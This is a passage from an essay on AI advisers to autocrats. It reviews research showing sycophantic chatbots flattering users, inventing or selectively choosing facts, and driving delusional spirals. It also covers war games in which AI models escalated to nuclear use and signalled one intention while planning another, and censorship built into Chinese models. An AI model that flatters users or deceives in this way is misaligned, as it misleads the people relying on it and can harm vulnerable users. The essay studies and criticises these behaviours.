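*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test whether a flattering chatbot can mislead someone who isn't gullible. The imaginary user in the model updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The model works for any question with two possible answers. Suppose a ruler wonders whether a neighbouring army would fight if he invaded. In fact it would, but he starts at 50–50. He then talks to a chatbot in rounds, each with four steps:

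1. He states an opinion. If he is 70% sure that the army would collapse, there is a 70% chance that he says so.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one claim. When it is impartial, it picks one of the two facts at random. When it is sycophantic, it picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion he has just stated.
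4. He updates his belief as though the chatbot were always impartial.

The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which the chatbot flatters the user. Chandra and his co-authors call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 100%.

With these numbers, each misleading report multiplies the ruler's odds that the army would collapse by 1.5. The first takes him from 50% to 60% sure, the second to 69% and the third to 77%. He reaches 99% when misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve. An impartial chatbot gives him a misleading report only 40% of the time, so his chance of ever reaching 99% is less than 1%.

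A chatbot that always flatters the user and can invent facts repeats his opinion back to him. He becomes convinced of whichever answer he first leaned towards, so the rate of catastrophic spirals reaches 50%. Even at a sycophancy rate of 10%, Chandra and colleagues found significantly more spirals than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled users, but less often, because it didn't respond to their growing conviction.

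### Misleading him with true facts

Chandra and his co-authors tested whether preventing the chatbot from inventing anything would help, using a "factual" sycophant that could only choose between its two true facts. It caused fewer spirals, but still significantly more than an impartial chatbot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

A little arithmetic shows why. When the ruler says that the army would collapse, a chatbot that always flatters him can support him unless both facts point to the truth. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so he hears a misleading fact 64% of the time. When he says that the army would fight, he hears a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which happens 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time. If *b* is his belief that the army would collapse, the chance that the next report misleads him is

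0.64*b* + 0.16(1 − *b*) = 0.16 + 0.48*b*.

At *b* = 50% this comes to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so at first the flattery does no harm on average. But once he is about 71% sure of the falsehood, more than half of the reports he hears will mislead him. Three misleading reports in a row at the start are enough to push him past that point. Under these assumptions, roughly 15% of such rulers would eventually become 99% sure that the army would collapse, even though the chatbot never lied.

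The same process makes a ruler whose first impression happens to be right more confident in the truth. A sycophantic adviser in this model makes early impressions harder to reverse but doesn't push the ruler toward any particular view. The danger is greatest for a ruler who starts with a mistaken impression.

### Does it help to know about the flattery?

Chandra and his co-authors then gave the user a correct understanding of how the chatbot worked. She knew that it might flatter her but not how often, so she had to estimate its sycophancy rate and the answer to her question at the same time. She did much better, but at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates they became less common, because the flattery was easy to notice and she stopped believing the chatbot.

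When the same user talked to a chatbot that flattered her using only facts, spirals were significantly more common than normal at every sycophancy rate from 20% upwards. The factual chatbot misled her more often than the one that invented things, probably because selectively chosen facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

Someone who knows the adviser's strategy can still lose by listening. Chandra and his co-authors compare this to "Bayesian persuasion", a well-known result about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of every seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed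 the investigation, but can't tell which of the incriminated defendants are innocent.

The title of their article makes the danger to ideal reasoners sound greater than it is. The user who spirals up to half the time reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. If a user has a correct picture of the chatbot and starts at even odds, probability theory limits how often she can become 99% sure of something false to about one case in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and his co-authors acknowledge that the two remedies can bring the problem down to slightly above its normal rate, but reply that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots. That argument applies less to a tyrant, who is only one user, though he may ask his chatbot about many wars.

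The user in the model also learns about the world only from the chatbot. Most people have friends and newspapers that might contradict it. An isolated dictator is closer to the user in the model, though he can still learn that he is wrong from events such as a lost battle.

Real users don't always become sceptical when they notice that a chatbot is flattering them. Chandra and his co-authors describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe he was living in a false universe within weeks of starting to talk to a chatbot. He eventually suspected it was flattering him but carried on. In other studies, some people who noticed that a chatbot was sycophantic compared it to a yes-man and stopped taking it seriously, while others thought its agreement was valid or even welcome.

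The Human Line Project has collected almost 300 cases of people losing touch with reality while using a chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes an analysis of 19 conversation transcripts, in which chatbots encouraged grandiose or paranoid ideas and dismissed evidence against them. These cases show that this can happen, but they can't show how often it happens or how many of those people would have become deluded anyway, because researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong.

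### Measuring sycophancy

How much this matters depends on how sycophantic real systems are. Chandra and his co-authors cite, as a guide to the order of magnitude, an estimate by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that sycophancy rates are 50% to 70% across a range of leading models.

That estimate doesn't match the rate in their model well. Fanous and his co-authors asked AI models questions in mathematics and medicine, then objected to the answers and counted how often the AI models changed them. In most of the cases they counted, the AI model had been wrong and changed to the right answer, as an adviser should when someone points out a mistake. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one were much less common, and they are a better measure of harmful sycophancy. Still, in the model by Chandra and his co-authors, rates below 50% can cause trouble.

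Cheng and her co-authors compared how often models and people approved of what a user had done. The models approved considerably more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. A system that defends the right answer in algebra could still do badly on this test if it assured every user that he had treated his wife well.

Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and reported later that year that its next major model was much less sycophantic in the company's own tests. Developers can evidently reduce sycophancy when they want to, and they could also increase it for a customer who asked. The average sycophancy of commercial chatbots is therefore weak evidence of how a dictator's chatbot would behave.

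### Forecasting against experts

An adviser who didn't flatter would still need to be right. Forecasting tests are a fair way to measure an AI model's accuracy if the questions are about events that haven't happened yet, because the model can't have seen the answers during training.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the predictions of AI systems with those of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By the autumn of 2025 the best AI systems were more accurate than the public but less accurate than the superforecasters. That gap was closing steadily, and the institute's trend line showed AI matching the superforecasters around the end of 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the 2025 ranking probably understates how well AI can forecast now.

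An AI that matched superforecasters would forecast better than most of the people around a typical ruler. But many questions in forecasting tests concern prices, statistics and other things with plenty of past data. A ruler's most important questions are often about events with few precedents, such as whether his own troops would shoot at a crowd. Kuran's work on hidden opinions suggests that the information needed to answer that question may not exist anywhere.

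The questions are also neutral. Nobody tells the AI that he has already decided to invade and expects to win within a week. To see how much this could matter, take an invented example in which a neutral question gets the right answer, a 20% chance that the enemy will collapse. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The expected score of the honest forecast is

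0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16.

Suppose the ruler says he is sure of victory, and the AI raises its forecast to 60%. Its expected score rises to 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. A system that outperforms most experts in a tournament can therefore still be worse than useless to a ruler who asks leading questions.

No ranking of forecasters measures this shift. An experimenter could measure it by asking a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once after a user had confidently stated his view. She would have to ensure the user had no information of his own, because a good forecaster should move a little towards someone who might know something.

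### AI in simulated crises

Accurate predictions don't guarantee cautious advice, either. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had leading AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models reasoned in detail about what the other side believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. They used nuclear weapons in almost every game, though seldom in an all-out attack, and no model chose to surrender or give way. When one side made a threat, the other was more likely to escalate than to back down.

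In 2024, researchers found that earlier, much weaker models also tended to escalate in war games, sometimes suddenly. Payne's results suggest that better reasoning alone doesn't remove this tendency.

The models in these games played rulers rather than advisers, and nothing was at stake. A model trained on many novels and strategic studies about nuclear crises may treat a simulation as a story that ought to end in war. It might or might not be more careful in a crisis it treated as real. The games also had no user to flatter, so flattery of a warlike ruler can't explain the escalation. If an adviser had the same tendency, a ruler who asked neutral questions could still get aggressive recommendations.

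### An accurate adviser that gives way

Together, these findings suggest that how a ruler uses an AI will matter as much as how capable it is. A ruler who asks neutral questions and hides his opinion may get forecasts as good as those of the best human experts, but one who states his opinion and argues when the AI disagrees may lead it to abandon a correct answer and become more confident than before.

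Hiding an opinion from a model is harder for a dictator than for an ordinary user, because his speeches are public. A model trained on them could infer his views even if his questions didn't reveal them. He could have an official ask the questions anonymously, but the official would have to report the answers to him and would have the usual reasons to soften them. A model trained on censored material might also repeat the ruler's errors, however the questions were asked.

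Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI advised a real ruler. Researchers could get somewhat closer by combining the two kinds of study, giving some participants power over others and then letting them choose between a flattering AI and a blunt one. Tost and her colleagues would expect powerful people to resent an expert, but they tested only human experts, and a machine may not feel like a rival. Another difficulty is that people in the chatbot experiments preferred the AI that agreed with them, even though they had no special power and nothing to fear from the truth.

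## AI in autocratic governments today

The United Arab Emirates has made an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet, and Kazakhstan has given one a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund. In China, AI has spread through local government offices with less publicity. All three governments publicise these systems but not the advice they give, so outsiders know much more about how the systems work than about whether anyone follows their advice.

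### Seats in the cabinet and the boardroom

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid of Dubai, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would advise the cabinet from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* adds that the system would also be added to the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of every federal body and government company. It was meant to support their decisions and analyse them in real time.

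The system seems to have begun operating. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it in the present tense as a member of all these boards, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* treats it as in use since January. In April 2026 the government renamed the Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*, it reviews policies for the cabinet and also supervises the spread of AI through the federal government. Having both jobs gives the council a reason to report that its own AI adviser is useful.

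Ministers and board members read the system's output. The president, Mohamed bin Zayed of Abu Dhabi, is the most powerful man in the country. He approved the plan but doesn't chair the cabinet. No public evidence shows whether he consults an AI before making decisions about war or his own security.

Kazakhstan's system, SKAI, joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna in September 2025. The fund holds the state's shares in the national railway and the main oil company. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs on the fund's own premises so that no data leaves them.

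SKAI's vote gives it little power. In December 2025 Samruk-Kazyna said its board had eight members, apparently including SKAI. If the seven people all vote, SKAI can at most turn a four-to-three decision into a tie. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs the board. At SKAI's first meeting, it discussed how to carry out the president's directives on large infrastructure projects, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. So the president had already made some of the most important choices. A system that knows every decision since 2008 might notice that a proposal contradicts an earlier one, but it can't tell which earlier projects were mistakes unless somebody recorded the results honestly.

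Neither government appears to have published an example of a decision that its system changed. Unpublished examples may exist, since cabinets and boards keep their discussions private and both systems are new. Historians learned what Saddam Hussein heard from his advisers only because a foreign army captured his tapes of their meetings.

### Chinese officials and their models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download. Local governments soon announced that they were using DeepSeek's models. That February, the Shenzhen district of Futian introduced 70 "AI employees", supervised by officials, to check documents and direct residents' requests to the right department.

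These systems mostly do paperwork near the bottom of the hierarchy. They could still affect what the leadership knows, because a report that a model drafts in a district office may pass up through several levels of government to Beijing. Outsiders don't know what AI, if any, Xi Jinping and his closest colleagues use themselves.

### How political control enters a model

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that might incite people to overthrow the political system. A technical standard issued in 2024 sets out how developers should comply. Developers must check samples of their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, which includes politically forbidden content. The finished model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions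 it isn't supposed to answer.

But a model may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of acceptable questions about subjects such as China's political system and history. Developers therefore have a reason to teach their models to give the approved answer instead of refusing. The approved answer may mislead an official more, because he can at least see from a refusal that something is missing.

A chatbot can also be trained directly on the leader's ideas. In May 2024 the Financial Times reported that a research institute under China's internet regulator had built one on Xi Jinping's doctrine and other official material. It could answer questions and write reports, and the institute was using it internally. If an official used such a chatbot to assess one of Xi's policies and sent the result upwards, Xi might receive his own opinions back as independent analysis. Unlike the employee in Prendergast's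 model, who has to find out what his boss thinks before he can repeat it, this chatbot was trained on the boss's views.

China's 2023 AI rules don't cover organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. So China's leaders could, in principle, have a model that answers freely while their subjects use a censored one. They would still need to want such a model, and someone would have to take responsibility for building an AI that criticises the party.

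### What the models refuse to answer

Researchers can test only the models they can reach, which are mostly public. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test from February and March 2025 in which researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. Sometimes they got only an error message. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. Sensitive material, including references to government accountability, often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

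In those cases the model contained the information but left it out of its final output, which is easier to fix than missing information. *R1dacted* (2025) examined the censorship built into R1, which remains when people run the model on their own computers. But a government with a copy of the model can retrain it. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it said no longer avoided censored questions.

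Russian models have similar gaps. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two of them, YandexGPT and GigaChat, very often refused to answer Russian-language questions about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about foreign ones. Some of these refusals may not have been censorship, since the count included responses stating that the model had no information about the person.

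In a test from September 2026, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared how models responded to requests to express a political opinion and requests for help organising people. Chinese models refused to help with organising much more often than they refused to express an opinion, even when the activity was legal, peaceful and supported the government. They also refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little to do with organising. Research years earlier had found that China's human censors similarly often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets.

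When the researchers asked the models in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three models correctly identified 95.2% of the plain criticism as not mobilising anyone, so they weren't simply confusing criticism with organising. Only those three completed the task without refusing. An official who asked a different model to find signs of protest in a pile of complaints might get no answer.

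### Debt and military readiness

These tests used the kind of questions a journalist or dissident might ask. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Chinese models mislead officials about local debt or the state of the army, although a ruler needs to know about both.

A model could mislead a ruler about debt without refusing to answer any question. China's finance minister put local governments' hidden debt at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the companies through which local governments borrow owed about 60 trillion yuan. The two figures cover different debts, but a model trained mainly on official documents might give the smaller one without mentioning the larger. It would repeat inflated growth figures for the same reason.

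Military readiness is mostly secret, so a public model would have little information about it, and a private one would depend on what the army put into its files. If Saddam had used an AI adviser, its information would have included the same faked weapons designs that his officials showed him.

### The digital dictator's dilemma

Even an uncensored model learns from what people have written, and people who fear punishment don't write everything they think. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a government represses people, the less its data reveals about them, and the worse an AI trained on that data performs. He called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version of his research, calls it the "authoritarian data problem".

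*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested the idea on censorship, for which a machine has to recognise politically sensitive posts. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and used a Chinese social media company's model to score how sensitive they were. He found that AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say what they had been hiding. Training it on more posts of the same kind barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, beyond the reach of China's censors, improved it significantly.

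An invented example shows why more data might not help. Suppose people have ten ways of complaining about a lockdown but dare to use only four of them in public. An AI trained on a million posts learns those four, and one trained on ten million sees the same four more often. If people use all ten equally in a crisis, both systems catch 40% of the complaints. If posts from abroad contain four of the missing six, an AI also trained on those posts catches 80%.

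Both systems in this example would have caught every complaint until the crisis. A ruler who checked his AI's record before then would conclude that it worked perfectly, and he would discover the gap only during the crisis, when he needed the system most.

During the November 2022 protests against China's "zero covid" policy, people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, argues that Chinese censorship still needs human reviewers partly because people keep inventing puns and code words to get around automated filters. He adds that data from foreign posts is an imperfect remedy, because people who write on Western platforms often don't use the code words common inside China. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who hopes the censors will fail, but his conclusion about foreign data agrees with academic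 simulations that he cites.

He also describes how quickly the system can act once officials know what to look for. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi and Putin talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Discussion spread on Chinese platforms until the authorities suppressed it, and a WeChat user found that a joke about immortality he had sent privately to a colleague never arrived.

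Even with better detection, officials would have to decide how readily the system should flag people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a system that flags too many people provokes a backlash, while a more selective one misses threats. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city of ten million people contains 1,000 protest organisers. A system that flags 99% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else finds 990 organisers but also flags about 100,000 other people. A more selective system that flags half the organisers and one in 10,000 of everyone else wrongly flags only about 1,000 people, but it misses 500 organisers.

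Yang tested how well AI censors, not how well it advises a ruler. A system that estimated the public mood from the same posts would probably have the same blind spots. His experiment also predates today's best language models, whose training text comes from all over the world, much of it uncensored. The 95.2% result suggests that some Chinese models can already make fine political distinctions. Still, the researchers in that test wrote their requests in advance, and in a crisis people may use new slogans.

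It is also unclear how much a blind spot would endanger the regime. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 without reliable knowledge of public opinion. The protests of 2022 surprised it, but it abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks and stayed in power.

### Officials who filter the complaints

When people post their grievances openly, a ruler still needs his officials to pass them on. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) studied how this went wrong in one Chinese prefecture, a level of government between the province and the county. The prefecture's propaganda department collected online complaints and decided which ones to report to the province. Thousands of the department's emails, leaked in 2014, showed both the complaints it had reported and the ones it had withheld.

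Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 complaints and reported 590 (42%) of them. The table shows what happened to the complaints that accused officials of corruption, violence or other wrongdoing.

| Whom the complaint accused | Reported to the province | Not reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 17 | 61 | 22% |
| A county with ties to the prefecture's leaders | 71 | 116 | 38% |
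| A county without such ties | 68 | 68 | 50% |

A county counts as having ties if at least two of the prefecture's leaders were born there or had worked there. The department also treated similar accusations differently. In one county, people accused a police chief of torturing suspects into confessing, and the department told the province. In another, people accused city management officers of beating residents outside a building where officials were holding a conference on social stability, and the province didn't get the complaint.

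Pan and Chen checked whether the department was just passing on the most important complaints. After they allowed for the number of people affected, the tone of the complaint and other differences, the department was still 21 percentage points less likely to report accusations against the prefecture to its superiors. The evidence that it protected friendly counties is weaker, since a gap as large as the one they found for those counties would appear by chance about 9% of the time.

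The department also favoured cheerful complaints over angry ones, and complaints affecting one household over those affecting a group. The second comparison rests on few cases, because 95% of the complaints concerned groups. If it holds, the province was less likely to hear about group grievances, which are the kind most likely to cause a protest.

The department had little need to lie or delete anything. Most of the complaints stayed on public websites that the prefecture could not censor, and anyone in the provincial government could have read them. But provinces still relied mainly on reports from lower levels of government. The prefecture's leaders also controlled promotions in the propaganda department, so the people who monitored these leaders depended on them for their careers. Leaving something out was safer than making something up, because a superior who checked the reports would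 find nothing false in them.

These emails come from one prefecture, and the province may have learned more by telephone or from the police. But Pan and Chen found the same pattern of career incentives in 45 of the 54 other prefectures they examined. They note that by December 2016 Xi's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any leaders of the prefecture the emails came from.

An AI that read online complaints for Beijing could bypass the propaganda department. Some evidence suggests this can work, since Pan and Chen cite a study in which Weibo posts that mentioned officials' names and corruption predicted later charges against those officials. But someone would still have to decide which complaints the AI looks for and who sees the results. Local officials who knew that Beijing was reading the complaints would also have more reason to frighten people out of posting them, and the AI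 would then report less trouble where people were most afraid.

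## Arguments over whether AI advisers would correct or amplify error

Some people expect AI advisers to correct rulers' errors, and others expect them to confirm those errors. An AI that bypassed the officials who filter complaints would help only a ruler who wanted to hear the complaints. Some think that better advice is useless, or worse, when the ruler's aims are harmful. Advice may also matter less than force, because a ruler with obedient machines could blunder and stay in power.

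### An adviser nobody can bribe

According to Farrell's summary, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating all information and power in one place had been the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, but that machine learning might turn it into their decisive advantage. In the earlier example, news of a failed harvest reached the ruler only about a third of the time because it had to pass through five officials. If an AI reads the village's own records, the news depends on the honesty of only one official and reaches the ruler 80% of the time.

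An AI might also be more loyal than a minister. Egorov and Sonin don't discuss AI, so the calculation that follows extends their model and is not a result of theirs. In the model, a ruler falls either because his adviser honestly misses a danger or because the adviser sees it and hides it in return for a reward from the challenger. An AI has no use for a ministry or a bank account. If it always reports what it finds, the betrayal term disappears and the ruler's chance of losing power is

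*p* = *q*(1 − θ),

where *q* is the chance that he is vulnerable and θ is the adviser's accuracy. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with a ruler who is vulnerable 30% of the time.

| Adviser's accuracy (θ) | Ruler falls with a human adviser | Ruler falls with an AI that never betrays him |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.85 | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 0% |

With a human, the ruler does best to stop at a fairly good adviser. With the AI, he wants the ablest one available, even after allowing for the cost of precautions. If losing power would cost him *D* and a precaution costs *C*, each unit of extra accuracy is worth

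*q*(*D* − *C*) + (1 − *q*)*C*.

The first part is the gain from catching a real danger, and the second is the gain from avoiding a false alarm. The sum is positive whenever a precaution harms the ruler less than losing power would.

In the original model, a ruler who has killed his rivals chooses a worse adviser because he fears betrayal more. With an AI adviser, he has no reason to choose a worse one, however much he has to lose, so he could get good advice on foreign wars as well as on plots at home.

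The same change makes repression more attractive. In the original model, a ruler who executes a rival faces fewer challenges, but he can expect to be executed himself if he later loses. A ruler whose AI adviser never betrays him and never errs doesn't lose, so he no longer has his main reason to spare rivals. He gains by executing all of them, since each execution may spare him a challenge and the need for a precaution.

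Unlike Peng Dehuai, whose letter brought Mao bad news, an AI also isn't a possible rival, and a ruler who consults it in private can change his mind without losing face.

But suppose the engineer who maintains the AI can read its warnings before the ruler does, and can alter them. If the AI is never wrong, the engineer knows exactly when the ruler is vulnerable, just as the perfectly informed human adviser does. No punishment can deter him, and with the same invented numbers the ruler's risk goes back to 11.0%. A more accurate AI makes the engineer's treason more likely to succeed, so the ruler may prefer a loyal but mediocre engineer. The ruler could reduce the danger by reading the output directly and having several engineers check one another, though he probably couldn't check the model himself.

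### Evidence that confirms the ruler's beliefs

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) expect AI to make dictators' judgement worse. Their essay, *Spirals of Delusion*, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They accept that machine learning looks very attractive to an autocrat, because it seems to offer a way to find out what his subjects think of him. But officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and an AI trained on false figures repeats them. Biased predictions can also produce evidence that seems to confirm them. This happens in democracies too, but a dictatorship has fewer open critics to point it out.

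An invented example shows how such a loop works. Two provinces are equally loyal, but the ruler suspects one of them. His AI sends 60 of its 100 inspectors there. Every inspector finds about the same amount of dissent, so 60% of the reports come from the suspected province. Suppose the AI then assigns inspectors in proportion to the square of each province's share of the reports. The suspected province gets 69 inspectors in the next round, then 84, then 96. Almost all the recorded dissent now comes from that province, which seems to confirm the ruler's suspicion.

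The ruler could discover the mistake by sending inspectors to places chosen at random, but he would have to doubt his AI first. In a democracy, a newspaper or a court might discover the mistake for him.

Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims". Yang's experiment with censored posts supports the point about bad data, but nobody appears to have shown that such a loop has worsened a real dictator's decisions. The essay was also about systems that sort and predict, whereas a language model may have been trained on foreign newspapers and can explain why a suspicion might be wrong. The danger is that it may agree with a ruler who has already made up his mind.

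Loyalty doesn't prevent this, because betrayal and flattery are separate faults. An AI that wants nothing from the ruler's enemies may still have learned in training to please its user. The model can include this. Let *b* be the chance that the ruler believes he is safe, whether or not he is, and *s* the chance that the AI then drops a warning it would otherwise have given. His chance of losing power becomes

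*p* = *q*[(1 − θ) + θ*bs*].

Suppose the AI is 98% accurate, the ruler believes he is safe 80% of the time, and the AI falsely or truly agrees with him, whatever its own assessment, in 30% of those cases. The ruler would lose power 0.6% of the time without this flattery and 7.7% with it, slightly more than the 7.2% he risks with the human adviser of 85% accuracy. The comparison favours the human because it assumes he never flatters the ruler, but it shows that a fairly small amount of flattery can cancel a large gain in accuracy and loyalty.

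The ruler also controls how much flattery he gets. The Insider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* argues that the effects of military AI depend on which suppliers, systems and tasks officers choose. A ruler chooses his adviser in the same way. Econlib's *Why the Great Leap Forward Was Murder* applies to Mao the Roman historian Tacitus's remark that a man who gets angry at the truth shouldn't wonder why he never hears it. Mao had to ruin a marshal to silence him, and other officials saw it happen. A ruler whose AI annoys him could have it retrained, and the AI couldn't resign in protest or warn anyone.

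Flattery is easier to detect in an AI than in a courtier. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) discusses how an institution could keep the values of its AI systems from drifting. It could restart a system from an earlier state, or give several copies different information and have them debate. A ruler could use the same methods to test for flattery. He could tell one copy that he favours an invasion, tell another that he opposes it, and compare their forecasts. He can't do this with a foreign minister, who would remember the first conversation. The test takes almost no effort, so a ruler who never runs it probably doesn't want to know whether his adviser is flattering him.

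AI could also weaken the advice a ruler gets from people. Suppose five ministers form their views independently and each is right 70% of the time. A majority of them will be right 84% of the time. If they all start repeating the answer of one AI that is right 80% of the time, each minister becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. The loss would be smaller where ministers already repeat the ruler's opinion, as many do in a dictatorship.

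Ministers and officers can also object to an order or delay it, which gives a ruler time to reconsider. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) describes AI systems as already beginning to influence states' decisions about whether and when to go to war. If a ruler thinks such a system makes his generals unnecessary, he may stop hearing their objections as well as their flattery.

### When the ruler's aims are the problem

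Better advice reduces the harm a ruler does only if much of that harm is accidental. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives a reason to doubt that it is. He writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. Most of it, he argues, served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. Because people resist such a change, the government has to threaten them and carry out the threats on a massive scale to make them believable. Some people, such as aristocrats, couldn't have complied even if they had wanted to, because they couldn't change the class they were born into.

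If Caplan is right, much of the killing wasn't a mistake in Treisman's sense. An accurate adviser could have told the ruler that he would survive without it, but survival wasn't why he had ordered it. An adviser also skilled at carrying out plans could have made the killing worse by finding people who had hidden or had bribed careless officials. Accurate military advice might have stopped Hitler from invading the Soviet Union, or it might have helped him win.

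Caplan's argument is weaker for disasters that both a ruler and his subjects want to avoid. No ruler gains from a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm, so an adviser that prevented one would save lives however cruel the ruler was. Famine is harder to classify, and deaths in the Great Leap Forward are a large share of Caplan's total if he includes them. Someone who thinks Mao was mostly misinformed will expect far more from good advisers than someone who thinks he knew people were starving and didn't care.

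### Mistakes that might stop being dangerous

A ruler might also keep making mistakes but no longer lose power because of them. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, argue that surveillance and censorship systems with no human in the loop already amplify authoritarian power. Rulers fear strikes and mutinies because they need workers and soldiers. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that once AI replaces human labour, wealth and power will become more concentrated and society will be less able to resist.

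Treisman's ten kinds of mistake help to show how far this could go. He grouped them by what the ruler did wrong, while the table groups them by whose reaction made the mistake damaging. The last column is a judgement about a regime in which machines do most of the work of soldiers, police and officials, which Treisman doesn't discuss.

| Mistake | Whose reaction cost the ruler power | Would it still be dangerous? |
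|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security forces | Soldiers and police | Much less |
| Failing to repress or watch opponents | Plotters and protesters | Much less, if surveillance works |
| Violence that strengthened the opposition | Protesters, and soldiers or officials who changed sides | Less, unless foreign governments step in |
| Refusing useful concessions | Protesters | Less |
| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | Protesters and reformers | Less, since he could take them back by force |
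| Mishandling an election | Voters, then officials who accepted the result | Less |
| Dividing civilian supporters | Officials, clergy and business leaders | Less, if he no longer needs them |
| Domestic policy failure | The public and officials | Somewhat less, but he still needs money |
| Handing power to a secret reformer or a weak defender | The successor | Yes, unless he can leave power to a machine |
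| Foreign policy failure | Foreign states, and often his own officers | Yes, if a foreign state can defeat him |

In many of these cases, the ruler fell only because armed men or officials wouldn't help him. After Pinochet lost his plebiscite, he demanded a state of emergency, according to other members of the junta, and they refused. In Sudan, General Abboud allowed free debates to give students an outlet for their frustration, and within weeks he was a private citizen. If machines had enforced their orders, either man could have reversed his mistake.

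Voters and colleagues both matter less to a ruler who can ignore them. In 2002 Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, chose the untested Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor over senior members of his own party, who defected and helped the opposition win. A ruler who didn't depend on party bosses to win votes or run ministries could have passed them over safely.

Foreign states would still be dangerous. President Bakiyev of Kyrgyzstan provoked a neighbour that then worked to destabilise his regime, and obedience at home can't prevent that. Foreign policy failures contributed to an average of 17% of the democratisations Treisman studied, so most of the danger came from inside the country. Automation would not necessarily have prevented the other 83%, though, because many rulers made several mistakes, and some foreign failures, like Galtieri's, led the ruler's own officers to remove him.

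Automation also gives the ruler a new group of people he must not offend. Machines need electricity, spare parts and engineers. A ruler who ruins the economy may be unable to maintain his security forces, whether human or automated. If a few hundred technicians can switch the machines off, they hold the power the army used to hold. The ruler may find it easier to watch a few hundred technicians than an army, but any one of them could do more harm than a single soldier.

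### Dictatorships that could last for centuries

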